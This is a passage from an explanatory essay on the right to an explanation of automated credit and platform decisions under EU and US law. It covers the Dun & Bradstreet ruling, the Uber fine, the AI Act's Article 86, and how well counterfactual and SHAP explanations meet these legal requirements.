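- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The last item would matter if, for example, everyone aged 25 to 34 got the same number of points. CK couldn't then check her own points for age without knowing where the band started and ended.

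The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true, so Dun & Bradstreet would have to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then see whether the company really used the rule she had received.

She had good reason to be suspicious, since the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her over a bad assessment. The Viennese court saw clear signs that this information contradicted the facts, so the explanation seemed unfaithful in the sense used earlier. The court feared that the right of access would be useless if a company could satisfy it with an account nobody could check.

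### What the Court of Justice decided

The Viennese court asked what "meaningful information" has to contain, and the Court of Justice began by comparing the phrase across the official language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word for "meaningful" means useful, the Romanian one relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones important, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be relevant and useful, and CK must also be able to understand it.

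In the judges' view, the main purpose of the information in these cases is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their point of view and contest the decision. People can't do that properly if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. Selbst and Powles had made essentially the same argument.

The most important part of the judgment is in paragraphs 57 to 62.

The Court settled the old dispute in paragraph 57, where it held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. It used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it didn't have to claim that the recital was binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were therefore correct that the recital alone couldn't create the right, but wrong, as the law now stands, to limit Article 15 to general information.

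Under paragraph 58, the explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A convincing account of how a credit score might work isn't enough, nor is a correct description of some other calculation. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual profiling of CK differed from the equal weighting it had told her about, it had to explain the difference.

Under paragraph 59, companies can't satisfy this duty by merely sending people a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to paragraph 60, which draws on guidelines by European data protection authorities, controllers should find simple ways to tell people the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but they don't necessarily have to disclose the whole algorithm.

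According to paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the decision. Under the same paragraph, the complexity of a system doesn't relieve its controller of the duty to explain it, so a bank can't defend itself by arguing that its model is too complex to explain.

Under paragraph 62, the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in 2017. In the small credit model, the bank could tell the applicant that it used her income and her debt, and that both would have had to change.

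These rules clearly supported only part of the expert's list. CK was entitled to know which of her data the company had used, but the formula alone wouldn't have been an explanation. The judgment doesn't expressly require the company to disclose the value of each factor or the intervals, though a national court might decide that she needs them to understand her score. The list of other people's scores raised a separate problem, because those people have data protection rights too.

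### Who may see the trade secrets?

Austrian law made the problem worse because, as a rule, it denied people access to their data if access would endanger a business or trade secret of the company or a third party. A credit agency could therefore usually avoid explaining its formula by calling it secret.

The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. Trade secrets deserve protection, but they have to be weighed against the person's right in each case, and a member state can't fix the result in advance. Under Recital 63, a company also shouldn't use trade secrets as a reason to refuse all information.

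If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much CK may see. The judges relied on an earlier case in which they had allowed national courts to inspect personal data before passing all or part of them to the other side.

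This is a sensible solution to the conflict described in the section on outside auditors, where the bank chose what to reveal. The applicant may never see the formula, but someone with no stake in hiding it can check whether the explanation matches. This works only if the authority or court understands what it receives. The Vienna court needed an expert to work out what to ask for in a dispute over €10 a month, and few applicants can expect that much attention.

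### Questions for national courts

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves national courts to apply it, so its ruling for CK didn't include an example of a sufficient explanation. Paragraph 62 allows a court to accept an explanation of how changes to her data would have changed the result. It doesn't specify whether such an explanation is always enough, or how many changes the company has to mention, so a bank could still avoid disclosing how an applicant's postcode affected her score. Paragraph 61 gives the applicant some protection, since the bank must let her understand that it used her postcode, but that tells her much less than an account of the postcode's effect would.

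The Viennese court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check for herself that the explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice required an account of what the company actually did, and noted that she can separately request her personal data, including the credit profile, to check that the data are correct. It didn't give her a general right to whatever she would need to test the explanation, so in practice she may have to rely on an authority or a judge to test it.

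It is also unclear how far the right extends beyond fully automated decisions. Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" in the cases covered by Article 22, so it might apply in other cases too, but the Court ruled only on automated decisions in the sense of Article 22. If a loan officer reads the file, considers the model's score and decides for himself, the applicant can't safely rely on this judgment.

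The case also lends support to Edwards and Veale's warning. CK won in the Federal Administrative Court in October 2019 and was still waiting for an explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years later. A right that takes this much litigation to enforce is valuable mainly for its effect on how companies treat other customers.

### From judgment to daily practice

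Data protection authorities can spread that effect by telling companies what they expect. In April 2026, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a 31-page draft on the right to an explanation. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) reports that the draft's main distinction is between a general explanation, which companies must always make available, for instance in a privacy statement, and a specific one, which they must give when a person asks about her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had made a similar distinction, but the AP's draft requires both kinds.

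The AP's specific explanation would include the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, including the factors' weights and the intermediate steps, and the connection between the data and the result. Paragraph 62 of the judgment suggests that less might be sufficient, namely telling people what changes to their data would have led to a different result. A company normally has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complicated and it tells the person about the delay within the first month.

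In the draft, the AP also tells companies to avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly" in their explanations, following an Amsterdam court ruling. It rejects attributing a refusal to a high score for "FEAT_1_V.0.1", and prefers a plain statement that the amount requested had the most influence. A company may limit its explanation to protect a real trade secret or because of a demonstrable risk that people would manipulate the system. But it must still explain as much as it can, say that it has left something out and why, and tell the person how to complain.

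A case in Finland shows what an explanation can achieve. A man asked why a lender had automatically rejected him, and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. The case led to a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. But he had to know enough to ask, and many people may not. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, nearly two in five didn't know about their right to human intervention in automated decisions.

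The draft is not itself legally binding, and companies and the public could comment on it until 26 May 2026. The AP planned to publish the guidance later that year, according to CPDP's announcement of a May workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

National courts and authorities have begun to apply the rules. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations. In September 2025, the Austrian authority declared certain automated credit scores unlawful under Article 22. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

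### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement. This is by far the largest penalty for automated decisions so far. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system temporarily deactivated drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while deactivated. According to the AP, persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

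The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French authority, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in Amsterdam (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU.

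In a news agency report carried by Euronext, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year of the period and excludes drivers the system blocked on suspicion of fraud, so it doesn't show how many people the practice affected in total.

The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is 1.85% of that turnover, and the maximum for such an infringement is 4%, or about €1.78 billion. According to the AP, Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The appeal could well matter, because nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled or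 was under challenge, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

The AP penalised Uber under Article 22 for letting software decide alone, and under Article 13 for telling drivers too little about it, so even if the fine survives, it isn't mainly a ruling on the right to an explanation. The fine would also go to the state, and wouldn't give any driver the lost income or the reasons for a particular deactivation. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

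The case does show that a company can take a great risk by keeping people out of such decisions. The obvious way to reduce that risk is to put a person back in. But if the company does this properly, Article 22 no longer applies, and it becomes doubtful whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. The newer laws partly fill this gap.

### Decisions that a person makes with a computer's help

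The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of her creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. That intervention includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

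The word "involves" means that the refused applicant doesn't have to show that the computer decided alone, or that the bank drew strongly on a score. If a loan officer made the decision after looking at the model's output, she is still entitled to an explanation. The directive generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000 and excludes mortgages. Because it is a directive, she relies on the national law that implements it, and the details may differ between countries.

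Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a broader right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a system for scoring people's creditworthiness, choosing job applicants, managing workers or deciding on public benefits. Annex III also lists systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

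She can then demand clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This wording requires the organisation to explain how it used the system, but perhaps not how the system arrived at its output. A bank might have to say that the score was decisive and that her debts counted against her, without describing the calculation in detail. Courts could interpret "meaningful" to require more, as they did under the GDPR.

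| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right? | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing | A decision with such effects, based on a listed high-risk AI system |
| Can a person have made the decision? | Only if the human role is nominal, or another company's score largely determined the result | Yes | Yes |
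| Who must explain? | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The lender | The organisation that uses the system |
| What must they explain? | The procedure and principles actually applied, and the result | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| From when? | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

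The three rights overlap, but none covers everything the others do. CK could rely on the GDPR for her phone contract. The Consumer Credit Directive wouldn't help her, because it doesn't treat an ordinary contract for continuing services, paid for as they are provided, as credit. Article 86 of the AI Act might help her if the scoring software counts as AI. The Act probably doesn't cover a simple scorecard whose rules people wrote by hand, but the other two laws cover it just as they cover a neural network.

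An Uber driver can use the GDPR if software alone blocked him, and Article 86 of the AI Act may eventually help him if a manager made the decision on the advice of an AI system. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers his situation more specifically. It entitles platform workers to an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

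Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A bank would therefore probably explain a refused consumer loan under the Consumer Credit Directive first. Article 86 would matter more in areas such as recruitment, where people often use software to help them decide and no comparable law covers every case.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 and the high-risk rules for systems listed in Annex III were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU later split the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws, into a part on AI and a part on data. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), the EU adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026. That part postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems until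 2 December 2027.

The postponed rules include Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter of the Act. Someone refused a job in autumn 2026 could therefore argue that this right already applies to her, because Annex III lists recruitment systems.

The employer seems to have the better argument. Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system" listed in Annex III, and a listed system becomes legally high-risk only through Article 6. If Article 6 doesn't yet apply to the system, Article 86 doesn't cover it, even if Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026. On this reading, people can't use the right before 2 December 2027. A court could still disagree, so an organisation that already has to explain itself under the GDPR gains little by relying on the delay.

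### What the Digital Omnibus would do to Article 22

The data part of the Digital Omnibus, which is still a proposal, would change Article 22 of the GDPR, on which the right to an explanation depends. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The European Commission's text of November 2025 would instead list the conditions under which companies may make such decisions. These conditions look much like today's exceptions, but the Commission would add that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

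Suppose an online lender can decide on a small loan by computer in seconds, or have an employee decide by the next day. A refused customer can argue under the present text that the automation wasn't necessary, because the employee could have decided. Under the Commission's text, the lender could reply that the employee's ability to decide makes no difference.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that this change would let companies justify automation simply by designing a service that depends on it. The objection is strong, since almost any online business could describe speed as part of its service. But the current test leaves companies unsure whether they may automate routine decisions that many customers want quickly, and the Commission's wording would remove some of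 that doubt.

In the Uber case, the new text might have given the company a better defence for blocking accounts automatically, if it could show that this was necessary for its contracts with drivers. It would not obviously have excused the failure to inform them, because the change to Article 22 concerns when a company may leave a decision to a computer, not what it must tell people afterwards. The change could even increase the number of people who need an explanation, by leading more companies to automate decisions.

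The member states agreed their own version on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The accounts of this version by the Society for Computers & Law and in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) concentrate on matters other than automated decisions, and they don't show whether the Council accepted, changed or rejected the Commission's wording for Article 22.

Some of the Council's other changes could still affect people who want an explanation. Companies could more easily refuse requests as excessive if they can show abusive intent, for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm. This rule would cover requests for an explanation under Article 15, because they are requests for access. It is too narrow to pose much risk to an ordinary refused applicant. It might pose more risk to campaigns that organise thousands of similar requests,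 though they could answer that their aim is to obtain information.

A second change concerns which data the GDPR protects. The Council would keep the definition of personal data but add an article on pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a person's name. According to Lewis Silkin, the same data could then be personal for the organisation that can identify the person but not for an independent recipient that can't reasonably do so. The privacy group noyb fears that user IDs and similar codes would regularly fall outside the law, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). If data under such codes were not personal for a company that used it to score people, those people would have no right under the GDPR to ask the company how it had scored them.

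The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when the Council agreed its own. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations can start only once Parliament has done so. According to noyb, Parliament's members are divided. Most of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members have so far defended the present ones, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text and it takes effect, the current Article 22 applies, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet cases.

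## Can current methods produce the explanations the law asks for?

Current methods can explain a bank's refusal in a letter that is true, readable and specific to the recipient. They are less useful for contesting the refusal, because explaining how a model reached its output doesn't show that the output was right or that the bank was entitled to rely on it. The law also leaves the bank many choices about what to put in the letter.

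In effect, the European rules require an explanation that is true to the procedure the bank actually applied, understandable to someone without technical training, specific to the applicant, and useful for contesting the decision.

### Three letters about one refusal

The refused applicant in the small credit model from earlier has neither a stable income nor low debt. The bank could send her an attribution:

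> We compared you with an approved applicant who scored 100. You scored 80 points lower, with 50 of those points due to your lack of a stable income and 30 due to your high debt.

It could send a counterfactual:

> We would have approved your application if you had had both a stable income and low debt. Neither alone would have been enough.

Or it could disclose the scorecard:

> Every applicant starts with 20 points. A stable income adds 30, low debt adds 10, and having both adds another 40. We approve applications with at least 60 points. You have neither, so you scored 20.

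All three letters are true and about her own case, but the attribution could again mislead her into thinking that a stable income alone would get her the loan. Suppose she has a permanent job that the bank failed to record. She can learn from the counterfactual that fixing the record wouldn't be enough. With the scorecard, she can calculate the new score herself, and only that letter shows the 40-point bonus, which she might want to challenge as unfair.

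The scorecard letter does best here because the model is tiny. A letter covering a hundred factors would be unreadable, and the Court of Justice has ruled that just sending someone a complex formula isn't enough. A bank might also object that such a letter reveals its trade secrets.

She could not tell from any of the three letters whether the model's prediction about her was wrong, because the letters would be the same even if she would have repaid the loan.

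### The trouble with counterfactuals

Counterfactuals fit in a sentence, and the bank can check one by running the model once, so they seem well suited to the legal tests. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) add in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that businesses like counterfactuals because they can keep their models complicated and secret and generate the letters automatically. But the paper argues that such letters rely on assumptions that often fail.

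Suppose another bank gives one point for every $1,000 of annual income and eight points for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with 60 points. A man who earns $40,000 and has been in his job for 18 months gets 40 + 12 = 52 points. He would have got the loan with $8,000 more income, or with one more year in his job. Both explanations are true, so someone has to choose which one to send him.

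The usual method converts both changes to a common scale based on the training data and picks the smaller one. The letter will mention his job if a year of employment counts as much as $5,000 of income on that scale, and his income if a year counts as much as $10,000. Neither scale reflects how much money, effort or time the changes would take him. To find out, the bank would have to ask about his health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues point out that this would invade his privacy in order to respect his autonomy.

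The suggested change can also have side effects. If he takes a new job that pays $50,000 to follow the letter's suggestion of earning $8,000 more, his time in the job drops to zero and he has 50 points, fewer than before. If he had stayed six more months and got a raise of $4,000, he would have had 44 + 16 = 60 points and got the loan. The letter was true only if everything except his income stayed the same.

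More complicated models cause further problems. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could pass the favoured range. The bank may also retrain the model while the applicant waits. Loans come at different interest rates, and a letter that describes how to get an expensive loan may not help someone who wants a cheap one. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender could choose to explain how to qualify for whichever rate is most profitable.

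Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They often prefer several counterfactuals to a single one, and they suggest calculating a change in income together with the change of career it might involve. They also argue that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that the bank would have to lend to anyone who makes the recommended changes, even if it has since changed its model.

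However, sending more counterfactuals reveals more of the model. In this example, two are enough to reconstruct it. An income of $48,000 with 18 months in the job and an income of $40,000 with 30 months both lie on the line between refusal and approval, so anyone who knows the line is straight can draw all of it. Reconstructing a neural network would take far more letters, but Barocas and colleagues expect firms to reject methods that put their models at risk.

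Most of these objections apply to counterfactuals used as advice. Someone who wants to contest a refusal may learn most from a change he could never make. The Finnish borrower who would have got his loan if he had been a woman couldn't act on that information, but it gave him grounds for complaint. A method that mentions only changes people can make would have hidden those grounds. A bank could run two searches for each refused applicant, one limited to things the applicant can change and one that includes age, sex and other fixed characteristics. The second search would be possible only if the model used those characteristics or the bank knew which inputs acted as proxies for them.

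### What legal experts thought

For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues asked specialists in EU data protection law to judge explanations of loan refusals. They collected nine questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour. In the questionnaire, participants acted as a bank's internal legal adviser. Everyone saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of the individual decision: a SHAP chart for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and a pair of rules from the LORE method, one describing why the model refused her and the other what would have led to approval.

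The chart of the whole model did worst, because it did not cover the customer's own case. A small majority of participants thought the counterfactuals would help someone contest the decision, but most considered them unclear for an average consumer. Participants were evenly divided on whether the individual SHAP charts would help with contesting. They strongly doubted that those charts would let anyone check whether a decision was lawful and fair, and were also sceptical that counterfactuals would. One participant thought counterfactuals would make a customer happy but found them no help in assessing the risk of discrimination.

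Each participant judged explanations of a correct refusal and a mistaken one, and this made little difference to their answers.

Only six people judged the counterfactuals and four the rules, so the comparisons between methods mean little. The explanations were also mostly charts and tables, and several participants asked for plain text, so some of the complaints may be about presentation. The counterfactual letter above gives the same kind of information as a DiCE table in two short sentences. But better wording can't resolve the doubts about lawfulness, because a statement that less debt would have led to approval doesn't show that the bank was allowed to weigh debt as it did.

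### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability. They then worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. For Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, a method's total is the average of three marks between 0 and 1:

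- faithfulness, which is high if the explanation names only features that influenced the output and leaves out none that did;
- robustness, which depends on whether similar cases get similar explanations and, with half as much weight, on how hard the explanations are to manipulate;
- simplicity, which is high if the explanation names few features.

Their scores give these results for four of the methods.

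| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules) | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first because of its perfect score for faithfulness, but that score is hard to accept. In Merrick and Taly's example of a removals firm, a standard version of SHAP gave half the credit for a recommendation to lifting ability, which the model never used. If SHAP scored 3 out of 5 on both parts of faithfulness, its total would fall to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

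DiCE loses marks mainly because its answers can change from one run to the next. But a bank whose model has only a few features can try every permitted change and get the same answer each time. A counterfactual method with full marks for stability and DiCE's other scores would score 0.84, above SHAP.

Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't test changes to the scores. They got first estimates of the scores from ChatGPT, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. They warn that the totals don't prove compliance and suggest using them to choose promising methods. Even for that purpose, the ranking covers only part of what the law requires, because no score measures whether a person can understand the explanation or use it to contest a decision.

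### Explanation or justification?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and the reasoning that connects them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind the decision. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

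He bases this mainly on the Consumer Credit Directive, which lets a consumer express her view of the lender's assessment. To do that she needs arguments, and he doubts she can get them from a list of weights. He calls purely technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" because they formally satisfy the rules without helping anyone.

The difference between explaining a decision and justifying it matters most when the true explanation is embarrassing. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her postcode lowered her score by 30 points. That explains the refusal, but to justify it the bank would also have to defend its use of postcodes. The directive requires lenders to assess people on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The bank could easily argue that income meets this standard, but it would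 struggle to do so for a postcode, which would give the applicant grounds to challenge the refusal.

But a justification can be persuasive without reflecting how the decision was made. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the facts of a case and the output of explanation tools, with logical rules to keep the justifications accurate, though he acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact. A bank whose model relied on postcodes could then send a fluent letter defending the refusal of people with high debts. That letter would fail the first test, because it wouldn't describe the procedure the bank actually applied. The comparison with judges has a similar weakness, because an appeal court can check a judge's stated reasons against the case file, while the applicant usually has only the letter.

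A justification should therefore include a true explanation rather than replace it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues define an explanation as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as adding why the decision was right. Górski's position is less radical than his title suggests, since he would still use technical methods to find out what the model did, and have a person put the results into a form consumers can use.

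Some researchers hope to build justification into the technical methods. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) favours methods that set out arguments for and against an outcome, which is closer to how lawyers work. It hypothesises that these methods suit legal decisions better than explanations based on similar cases, which are intuitive but don't make the system's reasons clear. Any such argument would still have to match what the model did.

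### How American lenders give reasons

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since long before the GDPR. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B entitle a refused applicant to an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, anyone who makes an unfavourable decision based on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, must also give notice, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024).

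Regulation B requires the lender to disclose its actual reasons, including every principal one. In practice, lenders give at most four reasons. The regulation's sample form lists reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

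Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason. An official interpretation first published in 1985 suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The principal reasons are then the factors on which she falls furthest below that average.

The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and refuses a woman who has 45.

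| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 2 | 34 | 14 |
| Debt | 15 | 27 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 16 | 66 | 21 |

Her main problem is debt according to the first method and income according to the second. For a scorecard like this one, which adds up points, each shortfall equals the size of her Shapley value for that factor, calculated against the same comparison group. The official methods therefore resemble modern attribution methods, and their results also depend on whom the lender compares her with.

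They also assume that every factor has its own points. In the model with the 40-point bonus for having both a stable income and low debt, the bonus belongs to neither factor alone, so a lender must decide how to divide it. Shapley values split it equally. The 1985 interpretation gives no rule for this, and an opaque model may contain thousands of such interactions. Barocas and colleagues also say it isn't clear whether lenders use the official methods.

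An American notice to the applicant from the small credit model might list only "income" and "debt". This would be true and easy to read, and she would know which records to check, but not that she needed both advantages or how far she was from approval. Principal reasons do improve on counterfactuals in one way, by identifying what counted most against her, including things she can't change, while a counterfactual may mention only what would have been easiest to change. This difference matters because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is an anti-discrimination law.

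The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees these rules, applied them to complex models in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that they still had to give specific and accurate reasons even if they used a complicated algorithm. In the second, from 2023, it warned them not to pick a reason from the sample form unless it was the real one.

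The Bureau withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where it would reduce the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting back enforcement and, while it reviewed the withdrawn documents, would not prioritise action against companies that departed from them. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still listed the 2022 circular as withdrawn in its online library in May 2026.

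In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB claimed that many of the documents had departed from the statutes and criticised one on bank fees, but it made no specific criticism of the two circulars on adverse-action notices. The Center's summary therefore goes slightly too far when it states that the Bureau didn't question the content of any of the documents.

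The withdrawal didn't change the statutes or Regulation B, so a lender with an opaque model still has to give the actual reasons for a refusal. The lender now has less official guidance on how to do this, and less reason to expect action from the Bureau if it does so badly. But the duty doesn't depend on the Bureau alone, because other federal regulators and the states share some of its responsibilities.

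### Do explanations help applicants win?

The best test of these letters would be whether recipients understand why they were refused, contest mistaken refusals and get them overturned. The studies above don't measure this. State and colleagues recorded lawyers' opinions, Sovrano and colleagues scored methods from the literature, and Górski's argument is mainly legal.

Researchers often don't test explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite one survey in which only 21% of counterfactual methods had support from experiments with people, and another in which the figure was about 20% for explanation methods in general. Even an experiment in which people understand an explanation doesn't show that they would use it to challenge a bank's decision.

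Individual cases like the Finnish borrower's show that an explanation can matter, but not how often it does. A lender could find out by sending each refused applicant one of the three letters, chosen at random. It could then ask applicants to predict what would happen if it corrected a certain record, and count how many complained and how many complaints succeeded. An independent reviewer could check a sample of files to identify refusals that relied on wrong data. The most useful result would be the share of those refusals that applicants got corrected after receiving each type of letter.
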